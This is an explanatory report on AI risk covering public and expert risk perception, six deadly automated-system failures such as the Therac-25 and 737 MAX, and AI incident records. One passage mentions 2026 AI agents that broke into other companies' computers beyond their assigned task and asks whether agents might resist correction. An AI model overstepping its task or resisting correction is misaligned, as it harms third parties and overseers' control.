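Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, between February and June 2024. They showed some participants five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing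 style the same across groups.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

Headlines can raise fear a little, but an experiment with five headlines can't measure the effect of years of news and films. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after the first experiment that the question behind the quarter-point rise may have mixed up how likely an outcome was with how large its impact would be. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to be an especially good way to stir people to action. It was the weakest theme when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people.

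A longer and more personal argument may have more effect. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience before and after the event, with matched answers from 89 people. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

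The average answer rose by about six percentage points after the talk, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the talk's effect because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
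|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most and became noticeably more confident in their answers. Two self-described experts moved downwards, but that is too few to mean much.

This audience isn't representative of the public. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are unusual. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

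The survey compared each person's estimates before and after the talk, so it can show how members of the audience changed even though they were self-selected. It is fair to conclude that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of interested people who are new to the subject. But the study had no comparison group, so a talk by a sceptic might have lowered them just as easily. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and half of the audience is missing from the results, possibly including people who left because they were unconvinced. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The speaker is also a co-author of the paper, although he and Kestin list most of these problems themselves.

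### Error, or a wider idea of risk?

One explanation for the gap is that the public is making a mistake. People can easily picture a machine turning on its makers, and a frightening picture can make them ignore how likely the event is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated it in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) by asking students what they would pay to avoid bad outcomes. Probability affected their answers much less for a painful electric shock than for a loss of $20. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10.

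Feelings can also lead people to mix up risk and benefit, which should be judged separately. In the German study, members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit, and this link was weaker among the experts. The two need not be linked, since a system that runs a power grid could be both very useful and very dangerous. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people simplify by seeing a technology they dislike as bad in every way.

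Slovic accepted that laypeople sometimes lack information, but argued that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. Suppose four patients die in a drug trial they joined after a doctor explained the dangers, and four others die because their hospital used the triage software to save money and didn't tell them. An analyst who counted only deaths would treat the two cases as equal. Most people would say the second was worse, because the patients hadn't agreed to the risk, had no control over it, and bore it so that somebody else could save money. This is a moral judgement, so statistics couldn't prove it wrong.

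Survey answers about risk seem to include moral judgements. *Credible Threat* asked people about the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, and their ratings of dread and of morality largely merged into one factor. This result supports Slovic's view that people care about more than deaths, but it also slightly complicates that view, because it suggests that disapproval may affect how dangerous people think something is.

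The right explanation depends on the question. Consent and fairness matter a lot when a government decides how strictly to regulate triage software, but they don't affect how many patients it will kill. Slovic's argument might therefore explain why Germans rate self-driving cars as riskier than experts do. It can't explain why they think AI is more likely to escape human control, because that is a disagreement about facts and at least one side must be wrong. Vivid imagery can't explain everything either, because if it did, people would worry most about extinction, and in repeated surveys they worry more about jobs and misinformation.

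*Big bang, low bar* argues, in reply to the editors of *Nature*, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that logic, ignoring the size of the loss is as much a mistake as ignoring its probability.

### Experts have biases too

The classic studies treated the experts' ratings as the standard because the experts had death statistics to work from. AI experts have much less evidence, and several things could raise or lower their estimates.

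Familiarity with a danger can make people overconfident. Carbone and colleagues asked their Italian workers how much at risk they were from digital threats, compared with people of the same age and level of IT expertise. On average, people should be about as much at risk as their peers, but both the IT workers and the others thought they were safer, and the IT workers thought so more strongly. The researchers suggest that skilled people may come to feel they have risks under control.

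Career choices also affect which views are common among experts. Someone who believed that AI would probably kill everybody might not want to build it for a living, so a survey of AI researchers may miss some of the most worried people. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason for low estimates. Worried people are probably overrepresented among specialists in AI risk, such as those in the Delphi study. AI researchers' careers, and often their money, also depend on the technology, which may help explain why benefits count for so much in their overall opinion of it.

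People who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but they can also be more worried about particular risks, according to a research review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), *What Does the Public Think About AI?* Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI.

Experts' forecasts also tend to be only slightly more accurate than laypeople's, according to research cited by Brauner and colleagues. The AI Impacts surveys showed that AI researchers' answers change with the wording of the question. The risk assessors of the 1970s could look up how many people had died in car crashes, but AI experts have no such record for an AI catastrophe. An expert who puts the chance of one at 5% may be relying on imagination almost as much as the public does.

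## What deaths have automated systems caused in critical settings?

Investigators have spent decades working out how older automated systems killed people, though there are no death statistics for an AI catastrophe. Six unusually well documented cases involve a radiotherapy machine, a missile defence system that failed in two wars, an electricity company's control room, an airliner, a self-driving car and a nuclear early-warning system. About 470 people died in these cases, nearly three-quarters of them on two flights of the same aircraft model. The nuclear false alarm killed nobody, but it could have been by far the deadliest.

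Only the self-driving car is likely to have used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Programmers wrote the rules for the other systems by hand, so these cases can't show how often AI kills people. They are detailed examples of how a small fault gets past the people who should catch it.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that installed eleven of them in North America. For tumours near the skin, the machine used a fairly weak beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then evened out. The target and filter sat on a turntable. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the patient received a huge overdose.

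On AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and separate circuits kept the beam off in that situation. AECL replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. No authority held a formal inquiry. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

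Two of the deaths, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, began with typing errors. In March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then went back to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed corrections that the operator finished within that time. The turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to fetch help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. A second patient received an overdose in April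 after the same kind of correction and died within three weeks.

The operator is hard to blame because, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible, and the manual did not explain the error codes. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days, none of which had seemed to matter.

The third death, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different bug. While an operator set up a treatment, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times, adding one to a counter each time. The machine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 the operator gave the command to continue just as the counter was at zero. The patient should have received 86 rads of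 radiation and may have received as many as 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, but he died in April of complications from the overdose.

AECL was warned repeatedly. The first victim, in Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. When her hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an unspread beam, the company said no. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It then told the Yakima hospital, which had asked about an earlier patient's burns, that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and Leveson and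 Turner found no justification for the figure.

Users eventually found the fault when Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly. A physicist in Chicago then discovered the same bug in the older Therac-20. When students' mistakes triggered it there, it only blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam. Since the same bug killed patients on the Therac-25, this accidental comparison is the best evidence in any of the six cases about what prevents deaths.

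AECL first had hospitals remove the cap of the key used for corrections and tape over its contacts. After the Yakima overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had fixed the machine. The final repairs included a circuit, separate from the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. American law had required only manufacturers and importers to report such accidents, but since 1990 it has required hospitals to do so too. These remedies seem to have worked for the Therac-25, but thirty years later Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that radiation overdoses were still happening on other machines and that regulation of medical software was weak.

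### The Patriot missile system in two wars

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery from firing at a real missile. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains why.

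Once the radar had spotted a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next, and the radar searched only there. The prediction depended on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. This made the clock lose about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. After 100 hours the error had grown to a third of a second, and the radar was searching almost 700 metres from the right place.

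The army had designed the Patriot for use against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where each battery would run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. Israeli crews noticed that the system lost accuracy after eight hours, and their data reached the Patriot's project office on 11 February. A simple calculation from these data would have shown that the system would lose its targets after about 20 hours, but officials did not do it because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They corrected the software and, on 21 February, warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. By the time of the attack, the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours, since about the day of the warning. Switching it off and on again would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software arrived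 the day after the soldiers died.

The Israeli data came from recorders that American commanders had refused to use for fear of shutting the system down. After the war, the army tested whether long running times caused any other problems. Iraq fired the Scud to kill people, so the accident was the failure of the defence. A working Patriot might still have missed the missile.

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. One battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and killed both crew members. Another misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed the pilot.

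The two governments emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and concluded that the American crew had followed the rules, Aviation Week reported. The British defence ministry also blamed the American troops' inexperience, heavy reliance on technology and lack of equipment that could have helped them, according to The Register (2004). These explanations are compatible, since an experienced crew with better equipment might have noticed the transponder fault.

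The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought the way the Patriot operated was a poor match for the war. The system ran largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow. But in 30 days the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

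The crews were also out of practice at judging for themselves. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened their ability to track everything in the air, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Freedburg (2017) sees the same problem in automated cars and airliners, where people can't switch quickly enough from watching a computer to taking control.

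The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It noted that the identification system had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Yet the board called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none of them killed anyone or did any damage.

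### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that started in Ohio spread across eight American states and into Canada, affecting about 50 million people. It began on the network of the electricity company FirstEnergy, where power lines had short-circuited on trees the company had failed to trim. FirstEnergy's alarm software, which IT World Canada describes as alerting operators with sounds and on-screen signals, had stopped working. The operators did not realise this, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Like the invented triage software that treats missing blood tests as normal, the alarm software gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators had little reason to suspect trouble.

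The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was somewhere in about four million lines of code. But a joint American and Canadian task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. It found that the company could have stopped the blackout from spreading by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid reliability body NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation because people had decided how to run and maintain the system. The report is right that people were responsible, but the software failure belongs in the explanation too, because working alarms would have given even a badly trained operator a better chance.

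No count at the time captured all the deaths, because a blackout kills people indirectly, for instance through heat or failed medical equipment. In 2012, the researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the expected number and estimated about 90 extra deaths. Their estimate covers only one city, and nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if the alarms had worked.

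The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) wrote that the blackout could have been prevented. Above all, it recommended replacing the industry's voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones that carried substantial penalties. In 2005, Congress gave regulators the power to enforce such rules.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after six minutes, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

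Boeing had fitted the MAX with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be pitched up too far. The plane had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

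Boeing had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manual. It had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. A congressional investigation found that assumptions about reaction times were faulty, according to Business Jet Traveler. After the first crash, Boeing told airlines what pilots should do, yet the Ethiopian crew still lost control. Information alone may not be enough when people have only a few minutes to respond, several alarms are sounding and an automated system is counteracting what they do.

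The investigation's report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, described the crashes as a "horrific culmination" of mistakes by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. JURIST lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the report, people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed these concerns or did too little about them.

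Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree and pushes the nose down only once each time it activates. Pilots now learn about the system in a simulator. The committee also wanted "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to tighten certification.

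### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, summarises the case in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

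The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late.

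With the emergency brake switched off, Uber relied on a safety driver to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone.

Uber's car had detected only an object, and software that recognised a person crossing the road could have braked in time. This weakens Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, made before the investigation ended, that better vision software would not have addressed the real problem. They were right that the disabled brake and the pressures on Uber's engineers mattered.

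Uber told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is a weak test, because the engineers already knew which accident the software had to avoid. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads.

The self-driving car case is the only one of the six that probably involved machine learning, since developers of these cars normally use it to recognise objects. But the failure to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing was a design decision, and a programmer could make the same mistake in conventional software.

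### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had fired a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had orders to pass such a warning on, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. US-Soviet relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

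Petrov reported the alarm as false, mainly because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual a few minutes later. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. According to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet engineers later dealt with the error by checking the signals against another satellite in a different orbit.

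Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the popular claim that he saved the world can't be confirmed. They might have asked the same questions he did, or waited for radar confirmation. The risk was still serious, because they would have had only minutes to respond to a frightening warning from a system designed to be trusted.

Petrov's case also supports keeping people in charge of such decisions, but less strongly than it seems to, because he is famous for having been right. The operator in Tyler and the Patriot crews were also in charge, and their machines gave them misleading information. Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, a second source of evidence and a good reason to doubt the computer, while the Tyler operator saw a wrong dose reading and an unexplained error code and had been trained not to worry.

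### What the cases have in common

Four weaknesses recur. Both Patriot cases and the 737 MAX show all four, and the Therac-25 may too. A dash in the table means the accounts give no clear evidence.

| Case | Single input or safeguard | What users did not know | Earlier warnings | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software check of the turntable | Meaning of the error codes; earlier overdoses | Burned patients in Georgia, Ontario and Yakima | Possibly the cost of duplicate hardware |
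| Patriot, 1991 | The clock | How long was too long | Israeli data two weeks before | War |
| Patriot, 2003 | Mainly the identification signal | How far to trust the software | Poor results in exercises | War |
| Blackout | Alarm software | That the alarms had stopped | – | – |
| 737 MAX | One sensor | That MCAS existed (first crash) | Concerns inside Boeing; the first crash | Production schedule |
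| Uber | An inattentive driver | – | – | A new chief executive to impress |
| Soviet false alarm | Satellites of one type | – | – | Cold War tension |

Reliance on one input is the most consistent weakness and the easiest to fix. A second sensor for MCAS, a hardware circuit for the Therac-25 and another satellite for the Soviet system each provided a check that could contradict the first source of information. The check must be separate from that source, because a second program reading the same broken sensor would not have helped the Lion Air pilots.

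Early warnings look more obvious after an accident than they did at the time. Every large hospital and aircraft maker receives odd reports that come to nothing, and nobody writes investigations about those. The six cases can't show how much an ignored report or a tight schedule raises the risk of a fatal accident, because there is no comparison group of similar systems that had the same problems but killed no one. The Therac-20 is a rare example of such a system, but it supports only the case for independent hardware.

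Some of the failures to listen were still clearly bad. AECL told one hospital that it knew of no similar injuries, although it had already investigated a radiation injury in Ontario and faced a lawsuit over another in Georgia. Leveson says misplaced faith in numbers is another recurring cause. In thirty years of studying accidents that involved software, she always found that someone had used a risk calculation to argue that the accident could not happen.

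### Can older automation teach us about AI?

The best argument for applying these lessons to AI is that most of the failures had little to do with how the software was written. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it had real coding errors. In most accidents involving computers, the program did what its designers specified, but they had specified the wrong thing or overlooked a situation. The Patriot's designers assumed it would run for only short periods, Boeing assumed pilots would react quickly, and Uber assumed pedestrians would use crossings. Developers who train an AI system on examples also make assumptions, such as that the examples resemble the situations the system will encounter.

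The history of the Therac software also suggests that using one AI model for many jobs can be dangerous. Some of the code came from the Therac-20, where it had looked safe through years of use because the hardware masked its faults. Leveson concludes that software is only safe or unsafe in a particular setting. A company would repeat AECL's mistake on a larger scale if it used a general-purpose model to run a chemical plant because the model worked well in an office.

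These arguments help explain how automated systems cause deaths, but they are much less useful for estimating how often. Six famous accidents, chosen because they were investigated thoroughly, don't give a rate of deaths per hour of use. They show that software faults can contribute to accidents with more than 50 deaths, the level that the forecasting panel asked about. Each 737 MAX crash killed more than 50 people, and so did the blackout if the estimate for New York is right. An AI system in a similar position could cause as many deaths through an equally ordinary fault. But forecasters can't tell from these accidents how often companies will put AI in such positions, or how well they will protect people from it.

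General-purpose AI also has features that none of the six systems had. Investigators could find the fault in the Patriot's clock, calculate its effect hour by hour and correct it. An AI model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no single line of code to repair, and retraining it to fix one error could introduce others. Each of the older systems had one job, but people can give a general-purpose model tasks that its makers never considered. It can also explain a wrong answer in fluent, confident language, whereas the "Malfunction 54" message, though it didn't help the operator identify the problem, at least alerted them that there was one.

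The older systems could not look for another way to reach a goal, either. MCAS came closest to what people would ordinarily call a loss of human control, because it worked against the pilots and they failed to stop it. But it only repeated one movement, and pilots who acted in time could disable it with a switch. It could not have anticipated or blocked this. The agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 could plan several steps and go outside their assigned task. The older cases, including the Patriot and the Therac-25, don't show how likely such an agent is to resist correction.

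### Deaths that automation has prevented

A list of deaths caused by automation makes automation look more dangerous than it is, because nobody investigates the crashes that computers prevent. The Patriot missile systems that killed three airmen in 2003 also engaged nine missiles that might have killed many more people. Road crashes killed 36,560 Americans in 2018. The NTSB told the Senate that human error played a direct part in most of those crashes and that automation could significantly reduce their number. That reduction is a forecast, however, and human error is hard to define. Automated cars don't drive drunk, but they can still make other errors, such as misidentifying a woman with a bicycle.

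Aviation has the strongest record. Over several decades, airlines have introduced autopilots, ground-collision warnings, systems that keep planes apart and computers that stop pilots from flying dangerously slowly or steeply. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly fortyfold improvement. The later period was the safest in the study, even though it includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, training, weather forecasts and accident investigations account for much of the improvement, and the figures don't separate their effects from those of automation. Still, the figures make it very hard to argue that automating a critical system must make it deadlier.

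## What do records of AI incidents show about deaths?

Nobody keeps a record of AI accidents comparable to the one for plane crashes. Investigators worked out why two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, for example, killing more than 150 people each time. Most companies have no duty to report AI accidents, so the main public collections rely on news stories. These collections list deaths alongside incidents such as fake celebrity adverts.

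### Three collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases in which AI systems in use caused or nearly caused harm. Its founders modeled it on aviation incident reporting, but American law requires the aviation industry to report its incidents, whereas AIID depends on people who submit news reports and editors who check them. Each event gets a number, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828.

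The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it is automated. Software scans 150,000 news sources and groups articles about the same event. An event counts as an "incident" if harm has happened and as a "hazard" if harm could plausibly happen. When the articles about an event point to different labels, the monitor uses the most common one, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then fills in the type of harm and its severity. The total was about 18,100 in early October 2026 and 19,051 six weeks later, roughly ten times AIID's.

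The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all its cases from AIID. A language model sorts the reports by cause and type of risk and rates ten kinds of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents and advises readers to treat any patterns as indicative.

That advice is sound. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models did at least as well against the ratings the experts settled on after discussion, but because the experts agreed so little, matching their performance is weak evidence that a model can judge severity reliably.

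Most recorded incidents have little to do with deadly accidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026 in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Malicious people caused 567 of them (38%), and failures and limitations of AI systems caused 314 (21%). Most of the rest concerned discrimination, misinformation or privacy.

### How many entries involve a death?

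It is hard to get a reliable figure for the share of AI incidents that involved deaths. The OECD monitor has a tag for death, but the tag doesn't mean that anybody died. Of 33 of its newest entries in early October and mid-November 2026, four had the tag. Three were about United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and warnings about superintelligence from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the head of SoftBank. The fourth was about Ukraine sharing combat videos to train military AI.

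The titles of AIID's entries give a rougher but more meaningful answer. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, lists the entries added from May to July 2026. Eight of the first 122 titles (about 7%) link an AI system to an event in which people died.

| Event | Entries | Would it be an AI accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Killings by people who had reportedly used ChatGPT | 3 | Mostly not, since the killers acted deliberately |
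| Suicides | 2 | Yes for the one involving a chatbot, if it contributed; doubtful for the one involving an AI-generated video |
| Car crash with driver assistance reportedly switched on | 1 | Yes, if the system contributed |
| Air strike on a school | 1 | Disputed |
| Earthquake that an automatic warning system underestimated | 1 | Only for deaths that a warning would have prevented |

All eight titles contain a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". Some other entries may involve deaths that their titles don't mention. Even so, the table gives a fair idea of the entries. A few involve deaths, usually one or two at a time, and investigators have settled what the AI system contributed in hardly any of those cases.

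### Cars

Road traffic has much better data because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes since June 2021. The rule covers driver assistance, where a human must keep watching the road, and automated driving systems, where the car drives itself. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving systems. Six people were known to have died in the driver assistance crashes, and none in the others.

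Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer might learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of cars on the road or the miles they drove.

The clearest evidence of deaths comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. By the time the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Autopilot handled easy driving well enough that drivers stopped checking the road, and the car did too little to keep their attention. The deaths count as accidents, but they happened one or two at a time over several years.

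Fully driverless cars have a short record, with few deaths (the Tempe test car had a safety driver). In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates of how often human drivers crash on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

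Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, and the choice of human benchmark matters a great deal, although a gap this large would remain under many different methods. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the same distance, and whether Waymo's count was zero or one would be mostly luck.

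Crash reports also record which vehicles were involved, not who was at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic and killed a person. One of the stopped cars was an empty Waymo, so the crash belongs in the data on driverless vehicles.

An invented example shows why distance matters. A fleet of driverless taxis kills two people in its first year, when it drives 50 million miles, and six in its third, when it drives 600 million. A newspaper could truthfully report that deaths had tripled, even though the death rate fell from four per 100 million miles, about three times the human average, to one, slightly below the human average. If the fleet had driven only 60 million miles in the third year, the same six deaths would have made it about eight times as deadly as human drivers.

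### Medical devices

The US regulator, the FDA, publishes the accident reports that manufacturers and hospitals must file. It cautions that these reports don't prove a device was to blame and can't be used to work out how often something goes wrong.

These reports are even less informative for AI devices. Boris Babic and colleagues, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), examined the reports on roughly 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe. Software errors can be harder to notice than a broken pump. If software overlooks a tumour, the doctor sees an ordinary scan, and a year later the cancer is recorded as found late. Nobody files a report because the people involved may never suspect the software.

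Incident records can also include harm that AI may not have caused. Atherton lists a claim that an AI-enabled navigation system for sinus surgery contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023. Strokes can happen in surgery without any software, so a single report can't show whether the system made this one more likely. That would require comparing stroke rates in operations with and without it.

### Chatbots and suicide

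In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and more families followed. The suits generally allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and worsened the victims' mental health. AIID also has an entry for Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal who died in 2025. It records an allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene in her conversations before her death.

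These remain allegations, and by early 2026 neither case had produced a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, which meant only that her claims, if true, could amount to a legal wrong. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families, but companies settle for many reasons, so the settlement doesn't show that the claims were true. OpenAI has denied causing Raine's death and argued that he had used ChatGPT in ways its terms forbid.

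It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused a suicide, even with a full transcript. The transcript can show that the chatbot gave a terrible answer, but not what the person would have done after a good one. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and chatbots are now so common that many of those people will have used one, just as many will have used a search engine. Some may have confided in a chatbot because they were already desperate.

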